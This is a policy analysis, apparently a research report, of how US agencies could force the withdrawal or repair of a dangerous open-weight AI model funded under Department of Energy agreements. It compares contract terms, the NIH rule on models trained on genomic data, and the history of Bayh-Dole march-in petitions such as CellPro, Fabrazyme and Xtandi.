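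The record-keeping terms would help more with repairing a model than with finding copies of it. The parties must keep training logs, dataset histories and records of each model version, in enough detail to reproduce results and support safety audits. Under the funding agreement, the recipient must keep its research records for three years after the final report and open them to federal auditors. An investigator could use these records to work out which data or training step had weakened the model's refusals. But nobody has to record who downloaded the weights or trained them further. The agreement requires watermarks in the synthetic outputs but not in the weights.

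The safety terms may not last beyond the project. Safety and misuse restrictions survive termination only "as applicable by law and funding agreements", and the funding agreement places no such restrictions on a released model. By contrast, the data terms that limit foreign transfers survive without qualification.

### What the department can do by ending the award

If the recipient fails to comply with the funding agreement, the department can send a notice that lists the corrective actions and gives at least 30 days to take them. For a material failure, it can demand a plan within ten days. It can also end the award on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The recipient has 90 days to appeal a termination within the department.

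Termination lets the department keep any money it has not yet paid out, but it does not oblige the recipient to delete the model, return it or stop distributing it. The threat of termination is therefore strongest early in an award and very weak after the final payment.

Milestone payments give the department better leverage while the work continues. The department has ten business days to accept or reject a deliverable, and the recipient must correct a rejected one before being paid. An optional passage in the sample milestones requires the model to resist adversarial attacks and reduce the risk of misuse. If the award included that passage and the payment for the model was still outstanding, the department could refuse to pay until the recipient repaired the model. The repair would help at least later users, and the department would not need a formal recall power to obtain it.

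A few other provisions come close to a stop order, but they serve different purposes:

- **Classification.** The department can review research at any time to decide whether it needs to be classified. A recipient who thinks that its results need classification must restrict access for up to 30 days while the department decides, or 90 days for nuclear information, and must hand over anything classified. This could delay a release. It would do little about weights that are already public, and the clause is old boilerplate that still cites an executive order replaced in 2009.
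- **Research security.** The department can restrict access to data, increase monitoring or change the scope of a project, and the recipient cannot appeal. It can do so only for risks of foreign influence or breaches of the related rules.
- **Laboratory access.** A laboratory can stop a company's work on its premises for breaking safety or security rules, which has no effect on weights that the company has already taken away.
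- **Oversight.** The department may intervene temporarily in unusual circumstances to correct deficiencies that develop during a project. This is the broadest wording of the four, but it appears in a description of routine oversight alongside site visits and technical assistance, and it would be a weak basis for ordering a company to take down a model.

### The terms with automatic consequences

The Department of Energy wrote much stronger terms for two other concerns, the first of which is foreign control. A recipient under the proprietary data terms needs the department's written approval to give non-public data, or rights in the project's intellectual property, to an entity controlled from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Belarus or any other country the department designates. For two years after the award ends, this requirement extends to all foreign-controlled entities. A transfer that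 breaks these rules is "immediately null and void", so the department does not have to wait out a notice period.

A related term applies when a rights holder is in financial distress. If the department decides, in its sole judgment, that the distress creates an unmanageable risk of the material reaching a country of concern, all rights end immediately, and the recipient must take all necessary steps to secure the material and prevent its further spread. The term would be very close to a withdrawal order if it had a different trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

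The second concern is manufacturing. Products that use a subject invention must be made substantially in the United States unless the department grants a waiver. If the department finds a breach and demands title, the government immediately owns every subject invention made under the award, including those unrelated to the breach. The recipient gets no compensation and loses even the right to use the inventions. The department only has to give advance notice and a chance to comment. Anyone who acquires rights in an invention must accept the same term, and a licensee that breaks it loses its licence.

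That last feature is a flow-down clause that follows the invention to later licensees. The funding agreement's general flow-down provision covers only subcontractors and others who work on the award, and its examples include security and foreign participation but not AI safety. The manufacturing penalty would not work unchanged for unsafe models, because it takes away patents and a set of weights is probably not a subject invention. But the penalty does show that the department will ask recipients of federal money to accept automatic, severe penalties when it cares enough about an outcome.

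| Event | Consequence in the templates |
|---|---|
| Transfer of rights to an entity controlled from a country of concern | The transfer is void at once |
| Financial distress that risks such a transfer | All rights end at once, and the recipient must prevent further spread |
| Breach of the US manufacturing term | The government can take every subject invention under the award without compensation |
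| Missed milestone | The department can withhold payment or end the award |
| Release without the required safety testing | Breach of the data use agreement, with no specific remedy |
| Dangerous capability found after release | Report to the department, with no duty to repair or withdraw the model |

### Open releases

The ban on foreign transfers exempts royalty-free licences to the general public, such as open-source licences. The enzyme company could not sell its weights to a Chinese-controlled firm, but it could post them publicly, where the same firm could download them. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a foreign competitor from gaining exclusive control of publicly funded work. But an open release is the hardest kind to reverse, so a rule designed for safety would restrict it more tightly than a sale to one firm.

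When the laboratory and the company plan from the start to publish a project's results, they use a different bridge agreement, which comes without a data use agreement. They agree to claim copyright in the model, including its weights, and to publish it under an open-source licence once it is finished. The requirements for red-team testing, controlled distribution, incident response and safety logs are in the data use agreement, so they don't apply to these projects. Each party still has 30 days to object to a publication, but the publishing party only has to consider the objection.

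Fermilab's clause makes this division compulsory by requiring open research projects to use the open bridge agreement and other projects to sign a data use agreement. Unless the parties add safety terms elsewhere, the models hardest to recall will have the fewest safeguards before release. This looks like an oversight. The department probably associated open research with low risk, which is correct for most scientific models.

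Genesis-Science-1, the open-weight model the department is developing with Arcee AI, raises the same issue on a larger scale. The department announced the project in early August 2026 and closed the first round of contributions to the model's initial training a week later, according to Bennet's *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The department is inviting teams to build specialised versions, such as laboratory assistants and substitutes for simulations. Anyone who contributes a complete model must document how they developed its training data and evaluations.

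Each specialised version will be derived from a government-sponsored foundation model. Unlike in the enzyme case, the department may be able to influence the underlying model's licence. Bennet does not report which licence it will have. Under a permissive one such as Apache 2.0, the department and Arcee would give up the power to revoke permission when they published the weights. They could instead choose a licence that ended if a user ignored a safety notice, and that required users to impose the same condition on anyone who received a fine-tune. This licence would give them a legal claim against later developers, though they would still have to find those developers. It would also discourage some of the researchers the project is meant to attract.

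### The enzyme company under these terms

Suppose that the enzyme company signed the proprietary data terms, owns its weights under Option A and has the irrevocable deployment licence. It and the laboratory would have had to test the model before the company posted it, since a tool for designing enzymes could plausibly help with toxins. Outside researchers found the problem within a month, so a competent red team might well have found it first. This testing requirement is probably the most valuable protection in the agreements. The laboratory could complain of a breach if the company skipped the test, but not if the two of them tested honestly and missed the problem, because neither would have done anything wrong.

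Once the researchers published their findings, the company would have to report the matter to the department. The department could take the model off its own platform the same day and begin work on a repaired version. Forcing the company to act would be much harder. To issue a notice of non-compliance, the department would have to identify a breach of the funding agreement, and the company could answer that the testing requirement is in a separate contract with the laboratory. Even if the department won that argument, the company would have at least 30 days to respond, so the deadline would fall two months or more after the release.

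The department could avoid the argument by ending the award without cause. That also takes 30 days, and the department would then lose its influence over a company that no longer needed its money. The company could keep the original weights online throughout. If the company had tried to sell exclusive rights in unpublished weights to a Chinese-controlled firm, the sale would have been void immediately.

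### The NIH rule on models trained on genomic data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has gone much further for controlled-access human genomic data. Researchers who want this data must sign a contract, the Data Use Certification, that forbids them to pass the data or "Data Derivatives" to anyone outside the approved request and requires them to destroy both when the project ends. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) announced that the agency considers generative AI models trained on this data, including their parameters, to be data derivatives.

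That sentence brought the models under restrictions the researchers had already accepted. They may still train a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. They can ask to renew the project to continue using the model. The Department of Energy's templates lack this link between data and weights.

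NIH was concerned about privacy. A generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, which could expose the people whose genomes are in the dataset. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months after the notice, NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause and asked for ways to prevent such leaks so that researchers could share and keep their models. The rule is therefore a precedent for the legal technique, but not for withdrawing a model because it has dangerous capabilities.

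A December draft policy from NIH (2025) would extend controlled access to more types of human data, but its proposed changes to the genomic data policy include no new rule for generative models. It suggests a compromise for a related tool, the imputation server, which uses a reference collection of genomes to fill in missing parts of a user's genetic data. Approved researchers could build these servers from controlled data if they met security standards and a federal agency funded or operated the server. Outsiders could then use the server without receiving a copy, much as they use a closed model.

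If the laboratory had supplied its enzyme measurements on NIH's terms, the company could not lawfully have posted the weights. Only approved users would have had copies, the laboratory would have known who they were, and all of them would have had to delete the model when the project closed. On paper, these terms come closer to a recall power than anything in the Genesis Mission templates. But they work by preventing the model from spreading, and a company cannot build a business on a model it has to delete when the project ends. The terms also depend on people keeping their promises. GAO has recommended that NIH develop procedures to monitor compliance proactively and comprehensively, which suggests that NIH has relied heavily on researchers to follow the rules without being checked.

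## The march-in petitions and how each was decided

NIH's rule on genomic data requires researchers to delete the models they train on that data, but the agency has been much more cautious with patents. It has handled most of the petitions asking the government to march in under the Bayh-Dole Act and has refused every one it decided.

GAO's count of about a dozen petitions to all agencies is approximate because people differ on which requests to count. The fullest list is Knowledge Ecology International's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, though the group campaigns for cheaper medicines and filed several of the petitions itself. The list also includes other kinds of requests, such as a 1999 proposal that NIH share its rights in funded inventions with the World Health Organization. Excluding those and adding a 2021 petition that the list omits gives eleven. A blog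 post by eraycollins (2011) mentions a twelfth, from April 2011, about a drug that was already the subject of an earlier petition. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* counted only six in 2016 because it left out two petitions to the Department of Energy.

The table gives the eleven in order of filing. A dash means that the available accounts do not supply the detail.

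| Filed | Petitioner and product | Agency | Ground argued | Time to decision | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | CellPro; device for separating stem cells | NIH | Health need; slow commercialisation | 5 months | Declined: patients had access to both competing devices |
| 1999 | Ventana Medical Systems; genetic tests | Energy | – | About 30 months | The parties settled, and Ventana got a licence |
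| 2002 | Berkeley HeartLab; blood-fat test | Energy | Conflict of interest in licensing | – | Declined; reason – |
| 2004 | Essential Inventions; Norvir (HIV) | NIH | Fivefold price rise | 6 months | Declined: the drug was on the market, and prices were a matter for Congress |
| 2004 | Essential Inventions; Xalatan (glaucoma) | NIH | Higher price than abroad | 7½ months | Declined: same reasons |
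| 2010 | Three patients; Fabrazyme (Fabry disease) | NIH | Health need during a shortage | 4 months | Declined: a new supplier would need years to win approval |
| 2012 | Knowledge Ecology International and three other groups; Norvir | NIH | Higher price than abroad | Decided in 2013 | Declined: price gaps met none of the four grounds |
| 2016 | Knowledge Ecology International and a cancer patients' group; Xtandi (prostate cancer) | NIH and Defense | Price | 5 months at NIH | Declined: sales were rising and there was no shortage |
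| 2017 | –; Zinbryta (multiple sclerosis) | – | – | – | Declined; reason – |
| 2019 | Clare Love and David Reed; Xtandi | Army | Price | – | Declined; reason – |
| 2021 | Clare Love and Robert Sachs; Xtandi | NIH | Price | 16 months | Declined: the drug was widely available, and march-in would take too long |

The times for NIH run from the filing of a petition to the decision not to begin a formal proceeding. Because NIH never began one, its record can't be used to estimate how long a complete march-in would take.

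### CellPro and the injunction

CellPro, a small biotechnology company, sold a device called the Ceprate SC, which separated stem cells from a patient's bone marrow so that doctors could transplant them back. In early 1997 it was the only device of its kind approved by the Food and Drug Administration. But a federal court in Delaware had found that the device infringed patents belonging to Johns Hopkins University. Baxter, a much larger company with a licence to those patents, had a rival device, the Isolex 300, in clinical trials.

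CellPro petitioned on 3 March 1997 for a licence that would let it keep selling its device. Its lawyers included former senator Birch Bayh, one of the act's two main sponsors. CellPro argued that patients would lose a device they needed if the court stopped its sale, and that Hopkins and Baxter had been too slow to bring the invention to market.

Hopkins replied that NIH had no jurisdiction over the patents. NIH rejected this argument in its *Determination in the Case of Petition of CellPro, Inc*, relying on the university's own records. Hopkins had written to NIH in October 1984 that it was keeping title to the invention. It had then filed annual reports on how it was using the invention, and had given the government a licence that acknowledged the federal funding. These papers covered only one of the two patents that the court had found infringed, but the other came from the same original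 application. NIH could settle the point quickly because Hopkins had kept good records, which an AI company would lack if it had never thought of its model as an invention.

The rules at the time gave NIH 60 days (now 120) to decide after it received the owner's comments. CellPro sent further submissions on four dates between April and July, and Hopkins kept asking to respond. NIH eventually told both sides that it would count the 60 days from 2 June, and it issued its decision on 1 August, the last day allowed. The process took five months, even though NIH treated patients' access as its first priority and never reached the stage of hearing witnesses.

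NIH accepted part of CellPro's case on health, agreeing that the Ceprate met a health need as long as it was the only such device on sale. Doctors disagreed about how much such devices helped. The FDA had approved the Ceprate because it reduced the toxic effects of infusing bone marrow, and neither company had shown the FDA's advisers that separating the cells helped patients live longer. But NIH thought it wrong to substitute its own judgement for that of the clinicians and patients who wanted to use an approved device.

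The agency nevertheless concluded that Hopkins and Baxter were already meeting that need, because they had made two concessions while the petition was pending. They had asked the court for a softer injunction, which the judge issued on 24 July. It let CellPro keep selling the device until three months after the FDA approved a licensed alternative, but required CellPro to pay Baxter 60 percent of its additional profit from the sales. Baxter had also promised to install its own device for free at any hospital from which CellPro withdrew.

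The petition very probably caused Baxter's promise, since Baxter's chief executive made the promise in a letter to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to whom CellPro had addressed the petition. It is less certain that the petition softened the injunction. NIH wrote that Hopkins and Baxter had held back out of deference to the health need, and Knowledge Ecology International credits NIH with preventing full enforcement. But a judge deciding on an injunction would normally consider the effect on patients anyway, and this judge himself changed the terms Hopkins and Baxter had requested, which included all of CellPro's additional profit.

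NIH rejected the claim that Baxter had been too slow to commercialise the technology. Baxter's device had been on sale in Europe since 1995, and the company had applied for US approval a week before CellPro filed the petition. NIH also disliked what it called "forced attempts to influence the marketplace for the benefit of a single company". CellPro could have taken a licence from Baxter earlier but had chosen to risk a lawsuit.

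NIH kept the case open so that it could march in without a new petition if patients lost access. According to Knowledge Ecology International, CellPro still went bankrupt and its device disappeared, although some cancer doctors preferred it. The outcome reportedly surprised NIH, which had relied on the court's view that CellPro had enough cash to survive its appeal.

CellPro's petition sought the opposite of a recall. The patent's owner had sued to get CellPro's device off the market, and CellPro wanted the government to keep it there. A march-in could have cancelled the court order's effect only by giving CellPro a licence.

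### Fabrazyme and the shortage

Fabry disease is a rare genetic disorder that prevents people from breaking down certain fats, which can eventually lead to kidney failure and heart disease. In 2010 Fabrazyme was the only treatment on the US market that replaced the enzyme these patients lack. Genzyme made it under an exclusive licence from Mount Sinai School of Medicine, which had developed the invention with NIH money. A virus contaminated Genzyme's factory in 2009, and further problems followed. By late 2010 existing patients were getting about 30 percent of the recommended dose and new patients were getting none, according to the petitioners' press release, *Fabrazyme* (2010).

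Three patients from one family, Joseph Carik, Anita Hochendoner and Anita Bova, petitioned on 2 August 2010 after their symptoms had returned on the lower dose. In their *Petition to Use Authority Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2010), they relied on the health or safety ground and asked for an open licence, so that any manufacturer could make the drug. This should have been an easy case for march-in, because there was an unmet need and the patients wanted another supplier.

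NIH agreed that Genzyme could not supply enough of the drug, but on 1 December it refused to begin a proceeding. NIH wrote in its decision, quoted in a 2012 article by Knowledge Ecology International, that a licence was unlikely to increase supply before the patent expired, because another manufacturer would need years of clinical studies to win FDA approval. BioCentury's *Genzyme, National Institutes of Health metabolic news* reported at the time that the agency offered to reconsider if a company presented a plan to get a product approved before Genzyme could meet demand.

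Critics thought NIH should have granted the licence before expecting a manufacturer to come forward. In Knowledge Ecology International's *Statements by KEI and others on NIH rejection of Fabrazyme March-In Request*, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen asked why any firm would prepare to enter a market that a patent had closed. The patients had wanted the licence first so that they had something to offer potential manufacturers. James Love, who directs Knowledge Ecology International, added that NIH should have removed the barrier it controlled even if others remained. The critics had a point, since granting the licence would not have harmed patients. But NIH was probably right that it would not have ended the shortage. The agency required Mount Sinai and Genzyme to report any request for a licence within two business days, and nobody made one in the next two years. Love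 could fairly answer that a mere promise to reconsider was unlikely to attract a manufacturer.

NIH refused to march in, but its response to the petition required Mount Sinai and Genzyme to report every month from January 2011 to December 2012 on how much of the drug patients were receiving and what progress Genzyme had made in restoring supply. NIH (2013) closed the case in February 2013, two and a half years after the petition, once Genzyme reported that US patients were back on full doses. A similar arrangement would be useful for an unsafe model. A funding agency could ask for monthly figures on downloads and on progress with a fix without marching in.

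The petitioners claim that Mount Sinai made a further concession in its suit against Shire, which sold a competing treatment, Replagal, in Europe. The patients' press release describes an agreement between Mount Sinai and NIH that the school would not seek injunctions against infringers during the shortage. In Knowledge Ecology International's chronology, Mount Sinai obtained an injunction in Germany in January 2011 and NIH made it leave the order unenforced. The two versions differ on whether Mount Sinai gave up seeking injunctions or only enforcing them. Both come from the petitioners' side, and NIH's closing letter mentions neither. A letter from Mount Sinai's lawyer, Strauss (2011), does confirm that the school was keeping NIH informed about Shire's plans in Germany. If the claim is right, NIH persuaded Mount Sinai to limit its patent enforcement abroad even though the agency had just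 declined to use its march-in rights.

NIH's reason for refusing would not apply to AI. A new drug supplier needs FDA approval, but the United States requires no comparable approval for AI models, so another developer with access to the weights could publish a repaired version within weeks. The FDA also dealt with the contamination at Genzyme itself. According to the press release, the company signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and agreed to pay $175 million. The patients turned to NIH, the funding agency, only because of the shortage that followed the contamination.

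### Norvir, Xalatan and Xtandi

Most of the remaining petitions concerned price. In December 2003 Abbott raised the price of Norvir, an HIV drug it had developed partly with NIH money, from $1.71 to $8.57 a day, according to CBS News. Doctors used Norvir mainly to strengthen other HIV drugs, including those of Abbott's competitors. Essential Inventions, a group Love also led, petitioned on 29 January 2004. It proposed that generic manufacturers pay Abbott a 5 percent royalty and contribute to a research fund. It also petitioned that day over Xalatan, a glaucoma drug that Pfizer sold in the United States for two to five times the price in other rich countries.

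The Bayh-Dole Act defines practical application partly as making an invention's benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". The petitioners argued that an excessive price was not a reasonable term. NIH held a public meeting on Norvir in May, the only one in any march-in case. Bayh spoke on Abbott's side. He had represented CellPro seven years earlier and now worked for a law firm that represented Abbott.

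NIH's *In the Case of Norvir Manufactured by Abbott Laboratories, Inc* found that Abbott had met the test by making the drug and selling it widely since 1996. The agency left drug prices to Congress and the unfair-competition complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. It also refused the Xalatan petition in September, as FDAnews' *NIH Declines to Issue 'March-In' Orders on Pfizer's Xalatan* (2004) reported.

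NIH's treatment of the health or safety ground in the Norvir decision is more relevant to an unsafe model. In a single paragraph, NIH said that the FDA had approved the drug as safe and effective, that doctors were prescribing it widely, and that nobody had shown that marching in would relieve an unmet need. NIH was relying on another agency's judgement of safety, as it had with CellPro's device. The Department of Energy could not do that with the enzyme model, so it would have to decide for itself whether the model was dangerous and defend that view against the company's experts.

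According to Knowledge Ecology International, Abbott responded to the petition by withdrawing the price rise for federal programmes, which covered roughly 70 percent of patients taking HIV drugs. The group believes that this concession influenced NIH. The timing fits, but NIH's written reasons do not mention it. Abbott was also under pressure from members of Congress, who had themselves asked for a march-in and for a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the company.

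In October 2012, NIH received a second Norvir petition from Knowledge Ecology International and three other groups. They asked for a general rule that the government would presume a price unreasonable if Americans paid more than people in most other large, rich economies. NIH's *Determination in the Case of Norvir Manufactured by AbbVie* (2013) rejected the rule and the petition. NIH also objected that a licence to the six Norvir patents that came from federally funded work would not let anyone sell a generic version. AbbVie, which had taken over the drug from Abbott, owned another eleven patents that did not come from such work, some of which would last until 2025. The same objection could easily apply to AI, because a trained model may combine one federally funded invention with many private ones.

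In the same decision, NIH interpreted the third march-in ground, which concerns requirements for public use. In its view, this ground applies when a statute or regulation, such as a safety standard, requires the use of a patented technology and the owner will not license it to those who need it. Under this reading, if a federal rule required AI developers to build in a particular safeguard and a funding recipient held the patent on it, the agency could march in to make the safeguard available to all of them. That would make future models safer, but it would not remove an existing one.

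Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, produced the longest dispute. It came from University of California research that NIH and the Army had helped fund. When Knowledge Ecology International and the Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment petitioned in January 2016, its average wholesale price was $129,269 a year, and they pointed to much lower prices abroad. Unlike in the Fabrazyme case, there was a willing supplier. In April, Biolyse Pharma offered to sell a generic version to Medicare and other federal programmes for $3 a pill, about 95 percent below what Medicare was paying. NIH refused the petition in June because sales were rising and there was no shortage, and the Defense Department also declined. When the petitioners appealed to the Secretary of Health and Human Services in 2017, Francis Collins, the NIH director who had made the original decision, sent the reply.

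Clare Love, a patient with prostate cancer, petitioned the Army with David Reed in 2019 and the health department with another patient, Robert Sachs, on 18 November 2021. The department passed the second petition to NIH, which took 16 months to answer. NIH (2023) refused, noting that the petition contained substantially the same information as the one from 2016 and that doctors had treated more than 200,000 patients with the drug. It added that marching in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the remaining patent life and the length of the process. Love and Sachs (2023) appealed two days later. The Secretary upheld the refusal on 5 February 2024, more than two years after the petition was filed (HHS 2024).

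The argument about delay annoyed the petitioners' supporters. The Petrie-Flom Center's *How Soon Could President Biden Enable Generic Competition to Xtandi* (2023) pointed out that NIH had by then rejected three petitions over seven years, and that the head of a group funded by industry and universities had made the same argument a month before. The argument is awkward for an agency to use, because the agency's own delay strengthens it. The patents on Xtandi still had several years to run in 2023, and NIH thought that too short. Developers often replace an AI model within a year, so an agency that reasoned this way would never find it worth marching in on one.

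### Licences obtained under pressure

Ventana Medical Systems got the best result of any march-in petitioner. In June 1999 it petitioned the Department of Energy because it wanted to use a method of staining chromosomes that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had invented. The University of California, which operated the laboratory, owned the patent and had licensed it exclusively to Vysis, a maker of genetic tests. The department spent 30 months establishing the facts. The companies then settled, and Ventana got a licence.

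Knowledge Ecology International also lists two occasions when an agency itself threatened to march in. In 2001 the health department used the threat to obtain an open licence to stem cell patents held by a foundation at the University of Wisconsin. In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention threatened to license patents on a technique for making bird flu vaccines. The evidence that the threats worked is weak. For the stem cell patents, the list links to the final agreement and a press release, but not to a document that contains the threat. For the vaccine patents, it does not record the outcome. Ventana might also have settled without the petition, as companies in patent disputes often do.

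Still, an owner has a good reason to concede when march-in looks likely, because a compulsory licence would end its monopoly. The threat would have little effect on the enzyme company, which gave its weights away and so has no monopoly on the model to protect. A company that charged for access to a closed model would have more to lose, provided that the model used a subject invention. The agency could offer to drop the matter if that company fixed the model. No agency has tried this, but it seems a more realistic use of march-in rights than a formal order.

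### No petition for a withdrawal or a repair

Every petitioner whose request is known asked for access. CellPro, Ventana and Berkeley HeartLab wanted licences for themselves, and the patients and campaigners wanted other manufacturers to be able to make a drug. None of them asked an agency to take a product off the market, correct a defect or warn users.

The one uncertain case is the 2017 petition on Zinbryta, a drug for multiple sclerosis. In its list, Knowledge Ecology International describes the petition as a request to use march-in rights, the government's royalty-free licence and a "termination right", which probably means a power to end the manufacturer's licence. The organisation does not give the ground for the request, but notes that the drug later left the market over safety problems. Nothing indicates that the petitioners were worried about safety, and march-in cannot have caused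 the withdrawal because the agency never marched in.

The refusals, including the Norvir decision, therefore cannot show how an agency would respond to a petition about a dangerous product. NIH rejected arguments about price mainly because the products were widely available, whereas wide availability makes an unsafe model more dangerous. The decisions do give some idea of how slowly an agency would move. NIH took four months to decide against starting a proceeding over the Fabrazyme shortage, even though patients were deteriorating.

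### The Commerce Department and Harvard

Petitioners from outside government began all eleven of these cases. Agencies had only threatened to start the march-in process on their own initiative until 8 August 2025, when the Commerce Department became the first to announce publicly that it was doing so, against Harvard University.

In his letter to Harvard's president, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused the university of breaching its obligations to taxpayers and announced an immediate review of all its federally funded research. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* lists three failures he said the department would investigate: disclosing inventions late or not claiming title to them in time, ignoring the preference for US industry, and not taking effective steps to bring inventions into use. Harvard had four weeks, until 5 September, to list every patent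 from federal grants and prove that it had complied. The patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The government presented this as ordinary enforcement. "Taxpayers deserve the benefit of the bargain," Lutnick wrote when he published the letter, and he promised to find someone else to honour the act if Harvard would not. That position is fair in principle, since Congress attached conditions to the patents and critics have faulted agencies for decades for not enforcing them.

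The circumstances suggested a political motive. The administration had accused Harvard of failing to deal with antisemitism on campus, had frozen its federal funding in April, and was defending a lawsuit over the freeze when Lutnick wrote. Lisa Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter contained no legal theory and seemed clearly political. She also doubted it would hurt Harvard much, since many universities make little or no money from patents. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the act on behalf of universities and industry, warned that the government had to apply the law evenly. Even Justin Mendoza, whose organisation had joined petitions on Norvir and Xtandi, thought the letter was too vague and looked like an abuse of the act. He would have supported a march-in on a specific drug that was overpriced or in short supply. Harvard disputed the allegations.

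The legal basis was also weaker than the letter implied. Only the agency that funded an invention can march in on it, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from NIH and other agencies outside the Commerce Department. Late disclosure is not a ground for march-in, although the owner can lose title because of it. The other two allegations correspond to march-in grounds, but an agency has to establish them for a particular invention, and a review of everything a university has ever patented with federal money falls far short of that.

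The Harvard letter shows that an agency can act without waiting for a petition and can demand answers in weeks, which would help with an unsafe model. But Lutnick had to ask Harvard for a list of its federally funded patents, which suggests that the government did not have a complete one. The episode may also make it harder to use these powers for safety, because any developer that receives a similar letter can now argue that the stated reason is a pretext. An agency with a real safety concern would need to put its evidence about the model in the first letter.

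The threat had not led to a licence by February 2026, six months after Lutnick wrote to Harvard. That month, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights.

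## Why agencies never marched in: interviews, public comments and patent counts

GAO counted 129,643 patents disclosing federal funding that were granted on applications filed from 2000 to 2024. No agency has marched in on any of them. Love (2026) calls this a structural flaw in *Proposals for Reforms*, reasoning that some owner must have abused a funded patent in the 46 years since the act passed. Opponents of march-in argued, in a form letter that the Commerce Department received 3,241 times, that NIH had refused every petition because the right circumstances had never arisen.

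Refusal letters cannot settle why agencies never marched in, because an agency defending its decision need not mention a fear of upsetting its partners. Researchers have therefore asked officials directly. GAO's *Federal Research* (2009) draws on interviews with staff at the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, NASA and NIH, which together supplied 89 percent of federal research money. *Do March-In Rights Ensure Access to Medical Products Arising From Federally Funded Research?* (Treasure, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2015) draws on interviews with twelve experts on march-in, the act's legislative history and the records of five NIH petitions. Some of the experts thought NIH's reluctance showed the system working as intended, while others thought it showed a need for reform.

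### The draft guidance of 2023

The government has tried once to write down when an agency should march in. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023) invited comments on a draft that would have let agencies consider a product's price under two of the four grounds, practical application and health or safety. The draft did not define an unreasonable price. Of its eight hypothetical scenarios, the two that discussed price concerned water purification and respiratory masks in a public health emergency. None of the three drug scenarios mentioned price, although most people wanted to argue about drug prices.

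GAO studied the draft from October 2024 to February 2026. It sorted the 51,762 comments that took a side, interviewed 20 outside stakeholders, and questioned NIST and four agencies that had helped with the drafting. About 91 percent of the comments supported the draft, but that figure mostly reflects a letter-writing campaign. Ninety-eight percent of the comments copied one of nine templates, and a single template in favour of lower drug prices accounted for 42,587. Of the 1,022 comments that didn't use a template, 656 (64 percent) supported the draft and 366 opposed it. All 52 universities that commented were opposed. Universities know the licensing business well, but they also own many of the patents and would lose income if companies stopped licensing them.

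The agencies did not agree either. A subcommittee from ten of them met 15 times between December 2022 and May 2024 and revised the draft after the comments came in. NIST officials told GAO that they had meant the published version to represent a consensus. Yet some officials at participating agencies objected to including price at all, because they thought it would discourage companies from developing funded inventions. By December 2025 NIST had no timetable for finishing the guidance, and cited the lack of consensus and the change of administration. The Bayh-Dole Coalition had asked President Trump in March 2025 to reverse the draft, but his administration had not rescinded it, according to the American Institute of Physics. An agency that wanted to march in over an unsafe model would therefore have no agreed guidance to follow. The draft would have helped little anyway, because its treatment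 of health or safety, as GAO summarizes it, deals with owners who exploit a need to charge an extreme price.

### Narrow legal grounds

Agencies have usually said that the law did not let them do what the petitioners asked. In the price cases, NIH was satisfied once a drug was on sale, and Love (2026) replies that this ignores the words "on reasonable terms". Dozens of academics similarly argued in a 2022 letter, quoted by Public Citizen, that excessive pricing alone should be enough to justify marching in.

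The critics have good support in the act's history. In slides for a 2017 talk, Kesselheim cited an industry spokesperson who accepted that a contractor should have to license its patents if it failed to supply the market at a fair price. Kesselheim suggested that Congress may have left price out of the text because the act at first covered only small businesses and non-profits. No court has ruled on whether an agency can march in over price. An agency that wanted to do so had at least a respectable argument, so the act's wording cannot fully explain why none tried.

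This dispute has almost no bearing on the enzyme model, which its maker gives away. If the critics won, the Department of Energy could march in on an overpriced model, but that would still mean licensing another supplier.

### Products with many patents

A march-in reaches only patents that came from federally funded work, and most drugs have other patents. In *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices*, Ouellette and Sampat (2024) looked for federal funding behind the patents that companies had listed with the Food and Drug Administration since 1985. They searched each patent's text, later corrections, NIH's grant database and a government register, and read the remaining university patents by hand. Of 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022, 68 had at least one patent subject to the Bayh-Dole Act, and only 18, or 2 percent of the 883, had no other patents.

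Holtkamp, Oliver and Scott (2024), researchers at the health department, reached a similar result for drugs on the market in February 2024 in *An Examination of March-in Rights and Drug Products with Government-Interest Patents*. Counting each strength and form of a drug as a separate product, they found 63 products with at least one government-interest patent, meaning a patent on an invention made with federal funding. Of these, 13 had only such patents. The other 50 had an average of 6.8 patents each, of which three were government-interest patents. The researchers estimated that early generic competition would save buyers $12.0 billion on all 63 products and about $0.2 billion on the 13, so nearly all the savings were in products that a march-in alone could not open to competition.

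Both studies cover only small-molecule drugs, the older and chemically simpler kind. Companies do not have to publish full patent lists for biological drugs, many of which are among the most expensive. The 2 percent figure might also understate what a march-in could do where the government funded the patent on a drug's active ingredient and a generic manufacturer could defeat the weaker patents around it in court. Ouellette and Sampat raise this possibility but did not sort the patents in a way that would test it. They did find that a federally funded patent was the last to expire for only 6 of the 50 drugs with mixed patents.

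Mixed ownership is an obstacle, but it does not explain the most famous refusal. NIH refused to march in on Xtandi, although it was one of the 18 drugs with only Bayh-Dole patents and a generic manufacturer was ready to supply it.

GAO looked for similar counts outside the drug industry and found none. It found that 13,720 of the patents that disclose federal funding, about one in ten, involve computer technology, but it did not determine how many products depend on them. Patents are also a poor guide to software. GAO cites one researcher's estimate that only half of the firms that do research patent their innovations, and another study in which firms with no patents accounted for more than half of product innovation.

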